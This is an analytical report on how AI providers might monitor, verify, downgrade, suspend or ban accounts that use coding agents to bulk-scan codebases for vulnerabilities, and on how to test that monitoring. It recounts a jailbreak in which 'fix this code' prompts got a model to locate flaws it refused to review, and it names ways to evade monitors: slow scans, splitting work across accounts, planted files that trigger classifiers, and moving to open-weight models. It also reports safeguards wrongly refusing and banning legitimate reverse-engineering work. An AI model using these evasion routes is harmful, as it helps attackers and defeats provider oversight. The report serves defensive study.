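Suppose, with invented values, that stopping a misuser prevents 100 units of harm. Moving an honest user to a weaker model does 1 unit of harm, a suspension does 10, and a permanent ban does 100. Changing the model is then justified when p is above about 1%, a suspension when it is above 9%, and a ban when it is above 50%. In the earlier example, precision was 3.8% after the breadth test and 8.5% after the security-question test. It rose to 18% once the provider set verified accounts aside, and was about 90% among the accounts that also attacked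 live systems with no sign of permission. High breadth alone would therefore justify moving an account to a weaker model, but only the precision in the last group is high enough to justify a ban.

The formula makes harsher responses look better than they are because it compares each one only with doing nothing. At 18%, a suspension passes the test, but it would lock out 240 honest users to stop 53 misusers, and a limit on new projects might prevent nearly as much harm. The formula also assumes that the response works. H for a ban is much lower than 100 if the operator opens another account, as Alibaba did when it moved its copying campaign to a second pool, or downloads an open-weight model.

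### Watching, asking and slowing down

Watching a flagged account does little harm to an honest user, but it gives an attacker more time. Account C opens 60 codebases a day. If one in twenty contains a usable zero-day, as in the earlier invented case, its operator gains about three more for each day the provider waits. Watching makes most sense when the provider expects to learn something soon, such as whether a burst of scanning ends with a software release.

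The provider can settle some cases faster by asking the account holder which bug bounty programme or customer the work is for and where the findings go, then checking the answers. But asking also warns an attacker, who may move to a new account the same day, so the provider should look for linked accounts first.

OpenAI already slows some accounts down. On certain GPT-5.6 models, a risky-looking request about cybersecurity or biology can trigger an extra automated check, and the user has to wait for it or retry with a faster, weaker model. If an account has recently sent many such requests, the check may run on all its requests, including those on other subjects. OpenAI says a notice about the check does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

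This measure depends on risky requests, so an account whose requests all look ordinary might never trigger it. A short delay would also make little difference to someone who leaves a program running overnight. A limit on new projects would work better. Suppose the provider allows a flagged account 20 unrelated projects a week and counts a project and its dependencies as one. Account A would use 11 of its 20, the consultant with ten clients would use 10, and account B would use 1, so none of them would reach the limit. Account C would need about 21 weeks for the scan it now finishes in one, and its operator would gain about one zero-day a week instead of 21.

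### Switching to a weaker model

Anthropic's switch to an older model mostly applies to a session, not an account. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* that when a classifier marks a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as cybersecurity, Claude Code reruns it on Opus 4.8. The session then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user changes it back. Anthropic's documentation calls this "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag".

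According to *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and web search results. A person can therefore trigger a switch with a file they did not write. If each codebase had a 1% chance of containing such a file, account B would have about a 12% chance of at least one switch in its week, and an account that opened 420 codebases would have a chance above 98%. A provider should not treat switches as separate evidence against an account with high breadth, because the breadth may have caused them.

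Switching a whole account to the weaker model would hinder bulk scanning but not stop it. Account C would find fewer flaws and have to sort through more false findings, but it could keep scanning. Anthropic's researchers found their 500 open-source vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, which is even older than the weaker model. Stricter refusals, like those GPT-6 Astra can apply to high-risk users, would interfere more.

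The provider also has to decide whether to tell the user. Van de Meer saw a notice with the name of the replacement model and a caveat that the safeguards "can sometimes flag non-cybersecurity work". OpenAI's users did not always get a notice. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying Codex user reports that the tool became slower and felt different one afternoon in February. The user turned on logging and found that the responses were coming from GPT-5.2. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) later gave flagged users a command for checking which model they were getting.

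If a provider moves a flagged account to a weaker model, telling the user is better than staying silent. Attackers can test for the switch, so silence does not reliably keep them from learning that the provider has noticed them. An honest maintainer is less likely to test, and may conclude that the strongest model examined a project and found nothing wrong.

### Requiring verification at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of the company's verification programme in February. It gave "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request whose intent is hard to judge, so OpenAI checks the person making the request. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and since August it has had two tiers, Blue and Red.

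Blue is for defensive work, such as checking reported flaws and analysing malware, and individuals can apply for it. Red adds advanced testing and research, and only businesses and other organisations can apply. According to OpenAI, at the end of November Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, while the newer GPT-6.2 models kept their standard safeguards unless the organisation had Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval.

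OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with the Blue tier, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Granting Blue is therefore much less risky than granting the Red tier, at least for attacks. The test did not measure searches for flaws across many codebases, which need none of these advanced techniques.

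Individuals must also protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a physical device that the user needs at login. OpenAI first announced this rule for 1 September 2026, then gave existing users until 1 October. The secret on the key can't be copied to another device, so someone who steals a password still can't log in. A user who removes their last key loses access to the programme and has to verify their identity again.

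OpenAI's rules on permission leave account D's position unclear. Users may apply Daybreak only to systems, applications or data that they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test or analyse. Many open-source projects publish an invitation to test their code, and OpenAI might accept that as permission. Where a project has no such invitation, the rules, read literally, would require the firm to ask its maintainers for permission. The rules are clearer about work for customers. OpenAI does not allow firms to extend Daybreak to customers or their workflows, and directs them to a separate partner programme.

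### Anthropic's tiers and the rule on customers' code

By 2 December, the three tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit on users |
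| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 users |
| OpenAI, Blue | Individuals and organisations | Checking flaws, malware analysis, incident response | Standard safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Red | Organisations | Advanced testing and vulnerability research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

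Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though demand was delaying Red Team decisions. Applicants for a higher tier get a lower one in the meantime if they qualify for it. If a provider demands verification from an account that is already scanning, it should limit the account's pace until it decides. At its normal pace, account C would open 120 codebases during a two-day review and 840 during a two-week one.

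The rule on client work matters most for firms scanning many codebases. It is clearest in the October version of the rules, where Anthropic requires separate approval for "running the model against a customer's code or systems", and a firm must apply for each service it offers.

Anthropic uses the term "managed service" for an arrangement in which a firm's own staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work, such as a list of findings. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services and aims to answer in about a week. By December, it had also begun accepting applications at the Defense level for products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves customers without approval.

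Suppose account D's 420 codebases belong to 60 clients. One approval for a scanning service could cover all of them, because Anthropic approves the service and not each client. The approval would show that the firm scans clients' code as a business, which makes a high count far less surprising. A dishonest employee could still add a few stolen codebases, because the approval wouldn't establish that each one belongs to a client. The rule governs access through the programme, so a firm that scans clients' source code with ordinary Fable 5.2, which allows such searches, might not need approval.

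Anthropic may turn an applicant down for reasons unrelated to past behaviour. It considers the laws of the country where the applicant works, whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and whether most of the applicant's customers are military, intelligence or police bodies. Lack of approval is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a provider that restricts every unverified account will also restrict some honest firms that could not qualify.

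Both programmes use verification to unlock work that safeguards would otherwise block. Safeguards seldom block searching source code, so to use verification against bulk scanning, a provider would have to require it of accounts that scan more than a certain number of codebases.

#### Borrowing from banks

Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme with the know-your-customer checks that US law requires of banks. A bank confirms who the customer is, learns what their normal activity looks like, and scrutinises riskier customers more closely. Helton, who tests organisations' defences by attacking them, joined the programme in April 2026 after Claude Code blocked a harmless question about Git settings. Approval took a few days, but Helton found the checks weak, and the approved account could still get help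 with work that the programme forbids. Anthropic has since added tiers and stricter requirements, so Helton's experience may be out of date, but it is a reason to keep monitoring accounts after approval.

The banks' second step would be especially useful here. When account D's firm applied, the provider could ask how many codebases it expected to scan in a normal week. If the firm answered 400, the provider would review a week with 4,000 but not one with 420. The firm would give this number before there was any suspicion, so an attacker would find it harder to inflate gradually than a baseline drawn from past activity. An attacker could still state a high number, but would have to justify it in the application.

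### Suspending, banning and telling others

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that a customer may temporarily lose access to the company's specialised security models if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, which OpenAI does not publish. Requests then return an error. A user who wants access back "before the 7-day period ends" can contact support.

The number of people a suspension affects depends on the customer's set-up. A company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models can send an identifier for the end user with each request. OpenAI can then suspend only that user, after warnings and human review. If the company sends no identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. If one of a coding tool's 1,000 users ran a bulk scan, that suspension would also cut off 999 honest users, even if the scan was correctly identified.

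A ban lasts until the provider reverses it, so the provider should have a person examine the evidence before banning an account. Suspension is the better choice in an emergency. If an account's agent starts sending exploits to a stranger's server, the provider can suspend the account within minutes and decide about a ban later.

Whom the provider should notify depends on what happened. If someone used a stolen key, the provider should tell the owner, cancel the key and leave the rest of the owner's account alone. If an agent broke into a company's systems, the provider should tell that company. Warning other AI providers could also help them, but the provider can't fully take back a warning that turns out to be wrong.

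The provider may have a list of the flaws that account C found. It could send the list to the maintainers, who could fix the flaws before the operator exploits them. This would protect users even if the operator had already copied the findings elsewhere. But it would also reveal what the provider had read in a customer's private work, and if the account turned out to be like D, the provider would have disclosed a firm's research before the firm had checked it. The provider should contact the maintainers only after confirming misuse.

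### Wrongful blocks and bans

Both companies admit that their safeguards catch honest users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work" and that the company is trying to reduce mistakes in secure coding. Anthropic loosened those safeguards a month later with Fable 5.2. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

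In February 2026, days after the launch of Trusted Access, a fault at OpenAI wrongly flagged some Codex users for cyber abuse. OpenAI appears to have fixed it soon afterwards, and affected users got GPT-5.3-Codex back without having to do anything. The user who found GPT-5.2 in the logs may have been one of them, but the timing is the only evidence. That user also reported being switched to GPT-5.2 again the next day, despite having passed OpenAI's identity check. If so, verification did not protect the account from the error.

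PiunikaWeb reports that in April, security researchers complained that Claude Code had begun blocking exploit work it had accepted a few days earlier. One blocked passage could also disrupt the rest of a session, because it triggered the safeguards again at each follow-up. Anthropic responded with a form for requesting an exemption. One researcher, Tim Becker, argued that the blocks mostly affected defenders, since serious attackers run models on their own machines. His claim about attackers is too strong, because state-linked groups such as GTG-1002 did use Claude. But attackers can move to other models, so his claim that the blocks mostly affect defenders may become more accurate as open-weight models improve.

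The best-documented errors came in October and November. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made it easy to use Claude Code or Codex for reverse engineering, which is working out how a program functions from its compiled form. People used it to revive abandoned gadgets or remove advertising from their televisions. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reported that Claude Code was now refusing such work and that OpenAI had warned, restricted or banned some Codex users.

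VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) describes several cases. On 12 October, one person reported losing a four-year-old OpenAI account after trying the tool. On 23 October, another, who had worked on Samsung televisions, reported a ban that cost about $500. On 2 November, a developer described getting a cyber abuse warning after a security review of their own code. Only OpenAI users reported bans, while Claude users described refusals and switches to an older model.

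On 26 October, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was working on a fix. Two weeks later, Cornelißen found no official statement or change of policy. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it restricted or whether it will restore them.

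Koebler reads the restrictions as large AI companies protecting large hardware companies. That explanation fits Anthropic's timing poorly, because Anthropic began blocking searches of compiled software with Fable 5.1 in September, before the trend Koebler describes. Matt Brown, a security researcher whom Koebler interviewed, offers the simpler explanation that the companies fear helping criminals and set their filters too strictly. The published rules support Brown's explanation, since Anthropic gives attackers' use of compiled software as its reason for the block.

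These reports come from the people affected, who may have left something out, and no one outside the companies can calculate an error rate from them. None of them involved scanning many codebases. They do show how much the response matters when a classifier is wrong. After the same mistake about a television's software, a Claude user got somewhat lower quality and a Codex user lost their account.

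Identity checks also produce errors. OpenAI apologised in November for a fault in its verification process. It then removed Blue access from the people affected and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would get it back.

### What a fair process needs

A user first needs notice that the provider has restricted the account, and a reason specific to the case. Without a reason, an honest developer can't avoid another warning or write a useful appeal. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes using Codex to build a tool that exports account records from the developer's own product. A cyber abuse warning arrived about a day later. The developer appealed and explained the project, but OpenAI upheld the warning without naming the request or the policy at issue. Someone replying for the company later promised to pass on the suggestion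 to make warnings clearer, but gave no date. The user in *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* had the same complaint.

Providers have a reason to be vague about why they flagged an account, because an attacker can learn from the explanation too. For bulk scanning, the provider can describe what the account did without disclosing the limit. It could write, for example, that the account searched 420 unrelated projects for flaws between two dates. The operator already knows this, and would learn that the provider tracks how many unrelated projects an account searches without learning how many it allows.

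A person should review each case before any ban or any suspension longer than a few days. The reviewer needs to see the account's activity and the user's explanation, and a different reviewer should decide any appeal. OpenAI's rule for suspending a single end user includes human review and warnings. Its verification process offers less protection, because support staff cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. It may also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

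Appeals take staff time, which is another reason to use strong responses sparingly. Suppose the provider suspended all 656 accounts that failed the two tests in the earlier example, and each of the 600 honest users appealed. At one hour per appeal, the work would occupy 15 full-time reviewers for a week. If the provider deletes account data after 30 days, it must preserve the relevant sessions until the appeal ends.

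Finally, a restriction should end on a set date unless someone finds a reason to renew it. OpenAI's seven-day period for its security models meets this standard. The company's account-level checks are less predictable because new risky activity can extend them. The checks will soon end for a developer who had one unusual week, but they might never end for a security firm without an exemption, because the activity that triggered them is its daily work.

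### Recommended responses for accounts A to D

| Account | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: dependency audit | Clear the flag without contacting the user | One project and its dependencies make up 98% of the codebases |
| B: one project | None | Its breadth never raises a flag |
| C: bulk scan, no reports | Limit new projects, ask about the work and offer verification | Nothing explains the scan, but nothing shows misuse |
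| D: security firm | Keep full access and check that its approval covers the work | Verified identity and an approved purpose |

An automated check can clear account A if the main project contains code that uses the dependencies. If the provider wrote to users like this one anyway, it would bother thousands of developers for doing what security experts advise.

Account C should not lose its access on this evidence, because its operator may be an honest researcher. The provider could limit it to 20 unrelated projects a week for 30 days and explain why. The limit should apply to every account the provider has firmly linked to the operator, or the operator could easily avoid it. If the operator passes the identity check and describes a plausible project, the provider can lift the limit and ask for dated hashes of the findings, so that it can later check whether the operator reported them.

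If the operator doesn't answer, a reviewer can renew the limit when the 30 days end. Silence alone doesn't justify a stricter response, since people ignore messages for many reasons. If the operator opens new accounts to continue the scan, the provider should suspend all of the operator's accounts while a person reviews them. If an account attacks someone else's live system with no sign of permission, the provider should suspend it immediately and ban it if the review confirms this. An attacker who accepts the limit and waits would keep finding about one flaw a week, but a stricter response would also punish researchers who behave the same way.

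Account D can carry on unless its 420 codebases belong to clients and the firm has no approval for client work. If the firm forgot to apply, the provider could give it two weeks to do so and let it keep its ordinary access meanwhile, though Anthropic's terms would also allow immediate removal. If the work suddenly comes from an unfamiliar network at unusual hours, the provider should suspend the login involved and call the firm, because the person scanning may have stolen the login.

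## Testing whether the monitoring works

Limits, checks and suspensions help only if the monitoring finds misusers. No provider appears to have published a test of monitoring for bulk scans, so this section adapts methods from tests of other safeguards and uses invented numbers in its worked examples.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Where the figure comes from | How it can mislead |
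|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of misusers that the monitoring flags | Test accounts, old cases, samples of unflagged accounts | It covers only misuse like the misuse tested |
| Precision | Share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers | Reviewers' decisions on real flags | Reviewers often can't tell account C from account D |
| Time to detection | Time from an account's first scan to the provider's first response | Test accounts, old cases | An average leaves out accounts the provider never caught |
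| Harm to legitimate users | Number of honest accounts restricted, how severely and for how long | Appeals, honest test accounts | Many people leave without appealing |

The detection rate should cover the whole process. In the earlier example, the breadth test flagged 80 of 100 misusers, but the security-question test kept only 56 of them, so the process detected at most 56%.

Test accounts can't measure precision, because precision depends on how rare misuse is among real customers. Reviewers have to estimate it, and they should report the cases they can't decide. Suppose they examine the 656 accounts that failed both tests, confirm misuse in 20, clear 300 and can't decide the other 336. Precision is then between 3% and 54%.

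Time to detection is better reported as the share of test accounts caught within one, seven and 30 days, along with the number of codebases each account had opened by then. An average leaves out the accounts that were never caught. If a monitor catches six of ten test accounts after two days each and never catches the other four, the average is still two days.

### Replaying past cases

The easiest test is to run the monitor over the stored records of an old case, as if the activity were happening now, and see when the monitor would have flagged it. A provider can repeat this after every change to the rules.

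Suitable test cases are hard to find. A count of codebases would probably miss both espionage groups, GTG-1002 and GTG-10007. The Apache Software Foundation's scan of its own repositories resembles account C much more closely than those groups do. With the foundation's consent, Anthropic could replay the records of that scan with the owner's identity removed and check whether the count flags them.

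Old cases also tend to make the existing monitor look better than it is, because a provider mostly knows about the misuse it caught. Cases the provider learned about some other way are more informative, such as the Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic that Anthropic first identified after a tip from outside investigators. If outsiders reported ten bulk scanners and the monitor had already flagged four of them, that would suggest a detection rate of roughly 40%, measured fairly independently of the monitor.

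### Test accounts

To test directly whether the monitoring catches bulk scanning, a provider or an outside auditor can open accounts and run bulk scans from them without telling the reviewers. A few senior people have to know about the test so that they can stop the process before the provider warns a supposed victim.

Test scans could uncover real zero-days. If thirty accounts each scanned 420 different codebases, then at the hypothetical rate used earlier, one usable zero-day in twenty codebases, they would find 630 zero-days that somebody would have to guard and report. The testers can avoid most of this by scanning old versions of projects whose flaws the maintainers have since fixed.

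Suppose the monitoring catches all 30 accounts. If its true detection rate is p, and each account is an independent test, the chance of a perfect result is p³⁰. For p = 0.905 that chance is 5%, and for any lower p it is smaller still. The 95% lower bound on the detection rate is therefore

0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

or about 90%. A perfect score is compatible with missing nearly one misuser in ten. If one of the 30 accounts escapes, the bound drops to about 85%, and to support a claim of 99% the testers would need 299 accounts without a single miss.

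Even the 90% holds only for misuse that resembles the tests. Thirty accounts running the same script at the same speed are closer to one test repeated 30 times than to 30 different tests. The testers could instead run ten fast scans, ten slow ones, and ten that each divide the work among several accounts. But catching all ten scans in a group would support a detection rate of only 74% for that kind of scan. The groups also need separate results, because a monitor could score 67% overall by catching every fast and slow scan but no divided ones.

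The testers should also run accounts that imitate honest users, such as someone doing a thorough dependency audit, the consultant with ten clients, and a security firm. These tests show how often the provider restricts legitimate work and how long an honest user takes to get the restriction lifted.

The nearest published precedent is the testing of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get around them before launch. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Researchers at Amazon did find a narrower way around the safeguards, and the government acted on their report three days after the launch. A test of account monitoring would also be unable to rule out narrower methods, and it would take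 longer because a slow scan lasts for weeks.

### Looking at accounts nobody flagged

Test accounts show only whether the monitor catches the kinds of misuse its testers thought of. A provider can look for other kinds by reviewing a random sample of unflagged accounts, but a plain random sample helps little when misuse is rare. In the earlier example, the breadth test missed 20 misusers among about two million unflagged accounts. A sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including even one of them. If the sample contained none, the provider could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6,000 of the unflagged accounts (0.3%) belong to misusers.

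The provider can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 5,000 accounts fall just below the limit and include ten of the 20 missed misusers. A random 500 of those accounts would contain one misuser on average and take about 167 hours to review. A smaller sample of all other accounts would help in case the provider is wrong about where misses are likely.

Unlike the others, this test intrudes on the privacy of people who have given no cause for suspicion, because reviewers would read their work. Reviewers could check the counts first and open the text only if the counts looked odd.

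### Appeals and the number of bans

Appeals give some evidence of harm to honest users. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* covers all kinds of bans. In the first half of the year, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The number of overturned bans equalled about 11% of the number of appeals, but only 0.4% of all bans.

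Neither percentage is the error rate, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and honest users probably appeal more often than fraudsters with many spare accounts. The number of wrongful bans is roughly 42,000 if every unappealed ban was correct, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. The provider could narrow that range by reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans. Appeals also don't show how often the provider was wrong to slow users down or move them to a weaker model instead of banning them.

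The number of bans is an even poorer measure of success. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024. The number fell to 690,000 in the next six months, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), then rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported in January. The latest figure is nearly eight times that. Better detection could explain the jump, but so could more misuse, more customers, or more mistakes.

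Anthropic doesn't break the 11.4 million bans down by reason. It also bans people for breaking its terms of service or opening an account in an unsupported country, so some of the bans may have nothing to do with harmful requests, let alone code scanning. Counting banned accounts is also misleading. If account C's operator divides the scan among 60 accounts, catching that one person adds 60 to the total instead of one. Limiting a suspicious account's new projects adds nothing to the total, even where that is a better response than a ban.

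### The Fable 5 episode

A monitor could score well on all these tests and still prevent little harm if the people it catches can do the same work elsewhere. The events of June 2026 are the best-known example.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded on 12 June by placing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

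*‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) relates an account of the technique by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. The researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security issues, but it wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". The model has to find a flaw to patch it, so the patches showed where the flaws were. The researchers then turned the output into test scripts by hand.

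Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating an exploit, and all eight models Anthropic tested on that task, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but about 100 security professionals argued similarly in an open letter that models of this class "are not uniquely good at these tasks" and that people were already using other models, including open-source ones, to audit code.

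The episode supports the objection for these flaws. It doesn't show that weaker models find as many unknown flaws, because the researchers started from code with known flaws.

If an operator sends "fix this code" to 420 unrelated projects, the security-question test would probably screen out the account because the operator never asks for a vulnerability. The agent would also edit every project, which makes the work look more like ordinary development. Breadth and dependency share would be unaffected. Any set of test accounts should include some that use this wording.

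Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Moussouris thought the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Fable 5.1 has since allowed everyone to search source code for flaws, a change that largely concedes Moussouris's point and makes monitoring more important.

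### How good the open-weight models are

If someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, its maker receives nothing from them and has no account to flag. In the Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a researcher says that an attacker with such a model can "operate with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

Attackers who switch from closed to open models lose less as the gap between the two shrinks, and it has been shrinking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On a long simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5,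 released in November 2025. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software. A downloaded model with similar test scores might not find as many, but by the summer an attacker could probably have used one to run a useful bulk scan.

Later models are stronger. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The test included 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 overall but never reached the final stage, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

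Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. It scored 81% on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, against 33.3% for K3, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and a version trained with that material scored 90.5%. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

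The cuts lowered the score by less than ten points, while the new training raised it by far more. The cuts also affect only Moonshot's models. The rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could use it instead.

Running the largest models privately takes expensive equipment. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, which at half a byte each would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory. A lone operator would have to rent machines or use a smaller model, but a criminal group or a state could readily afford the equipment.

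### What detection can still achieve

One reply to the objection is that the strongest closed models may find flaws that nothing else can. Moonshot itself ranks K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models. Anthropic uses the same reasoning in trying to block only "high-uplift" vulnerability finding on Fable 5. A lead of a few months matters if defenders use it to repair software before attackers get an equally good model.

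For bulk scanning, though, the reply is stronger for some targets than others. A heavily tested program such as Firefox has few easy flaws left, so an attacker gains a lot from using the best model. Someone who searches 400 neglected projects is mostly looking for easy flaws, and an open-weight model may be good enough for that.

A second reply is that attackers still use hosted models even though they have alternatives. All the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used Claude. That is weak evidence, since a provider can only report misuse of its own service, but outside evidence also supports the claim. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that criminals on underground forums were experimenting with private models and were mostly disappointed. One seller of attack tools called them "more of a burden than something productive".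 Lawfare describes a report on a lone hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies, but adds that open-weight models already speed up vulnerability discovery for experts.

The forum evidence is quickly becoming outdated because it predates GLM-5.2 and both of the newer Kimi models. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which covers the first half of 2026, finds that individual attackers increasingly run automated tools locally.

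Attackers also combine services. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security firm CloudSEK identified six AI tools, each with its own role. The attacker broke into live servers rather than scanning codebases, but someone scanning codebases in bulk could divide the work the same way, using a private model to search and sending only the most promising projects to a hosted one.

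The third reply holds even if monitoring doesn't stop the attacker. After banning the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic worked with authorities, other companies and victims to repair the damage. After a confirmed bulk scan, a provider could similarly send maintainers the flaws the agent found. Nobody can do this if the operator used a private model.

The amount of harm that monitoring prevents depends on all of these factors. Suppose 100 operators want to run bulk scans and 60 of them use a hosted model. A monitor with an 80% detection rate catches 48. If half of those give up and the other half switch to an open-weight model that finds half as many flaws, the harm falls by the equivalent of 24 + 12 = 36 operators. An 80% detection rate therefore reduces harm by only 36%, and this generously assumes that the provider catches all 48 on the first day. If only 20 of the 100 used a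 hosted model, the reduction would be 12%. Warnings to maintainers would raise both figures.

### What providers would have to publish

Outsiders can't currently make even a rough version of this estimate for any provider. They would need at least:

- what the provider counts as a codebase, over what period, and how many accounts exceed round numbers such as 100 or 400 a week
- how many test accounts of each kind the testers ran, how many the monitoring caught, and how many codebases each had opened by then
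- how many flags reviewers confirmed, cleared or could not decide
- the size and results of the samples of unflagged accounts
- restrictions by reason and severity, counted by operator as well as by account, with appeals and the time each took
- how many cases first came to light through an outside tip
- how much of the provider's traffic the monitor cannot see, for example because of zero data retention
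- how many maintainers or victims the provider warned, and how many flaws they fixed as a result

Most of these figures would not help an attacker much, but the test results by type could, since an attacker who read that the monitoring had missed slow scans would know to scan slowly. An auditor could see those results and the actual limits in confidence, and publish the details once the provider had fixed the weakness. Without an auditor, the provider would choose its own tests and could easily choose ones it expects to pass.

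The law already requires some disclosure. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai, in a format the EU prescribes. A similar format for account monitoring would let outsiders compare providers, which they can't do while each company decides what counts as a banned account.
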